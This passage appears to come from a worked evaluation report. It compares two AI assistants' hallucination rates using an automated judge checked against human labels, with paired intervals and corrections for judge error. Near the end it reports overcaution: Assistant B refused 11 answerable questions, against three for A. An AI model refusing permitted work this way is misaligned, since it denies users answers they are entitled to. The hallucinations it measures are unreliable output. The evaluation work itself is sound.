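| Total | 1,520 | 1,080 |
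| Coverage | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| **Claim-level rates** | | |
| Faithful, lower and upper bounds | 86.0% to 90.0% | 91.0% to 94.0% |
| Hallucinated, lower and upper bounds | 10.0% to 14.0% | 6.0% to 9.0% |
| 95% interval for the lower hallucinated bound | 7.7% to 12.3% | 4.3% to 7.8% |
| **Response-level rates** | | |
| Answers with a hallucination, lower and upper bounds | 40.0% to 50.0% | 25.0% to 35.0% |
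| 95% interval for the lower bound | 33% to 47% | 19% to 31% |
| **Judge accuracy** | | |
| Sensitivity | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Specificity | 174 of 176 (98.9%) | 184 of 186 (98.9%) |
| Hallucinated share of decided claims, corrected for judge errors | 11.9% | 7.3% |
| 95% interval for the corrected share | 7.6% to 16.2% | 3.2% to 11.3% |

Both assistants answered 177 of the questions. The paired comparison uses the judge's labels for those questions and counts only known hallucinations.

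| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 9.4% | 5.9% | 3.5 points (1.2 to 5.8) |
| Answers with a hallucination | 39.0% | 24.9% | 14.1 points (6.0 to 22.2) |

For the second row, 41 questions had a hallucination only in Assistant A's answer, and 16 had one only in Assistant B's. The formula for paired response-level rates gives $D = 25/177$, or 14.1 points, with a standard error of 4.1 points. Without pairing, the interval would have been plus or minus 9.6 points instead of 8.1, and matching the paired precision would have taken about 40% more questions.

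Assistant B has the lower claim-level hallucination rate in the judge's counts, however the undecided claims are resolved. Even if all of Assistant B's undecided claims were hallucinated and none of Assistant A's were, B's rate would be 9.0% and A's would be 10.0%.

The judge's errors are a bigger concern. After correcting for them, the difference in hallucinated claims is 4.6 points, with an interval from -0.7 to 9.9. The interval is this wide because the human sample included only 24 hallucinated claims from Assistant A and 14 from Assistant B. With 400 human labels per assistant instead of 200, it would just exclude zero if the estimates stayed the same. The response-level rates are uncorrected because nobody measured the judge's accuracy on whole answers.

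Refusals explain a little of Assistant B's lead. Assistant A answered 13 questions that Assistant B refused, and seven of those answers contained a hallucination. Some of B's refusals were therefore useful, but B also refused 11 questions that it could have answered from the documents, compared with three for A.

A one-sentence summary for the company's managers might read, "The judge labeled 6% of Assistant B's claims and 10% of Assistant A's as hallucinated, but B refused twice as many questions, and we need more human checks to confirm that its claims are more faithful."
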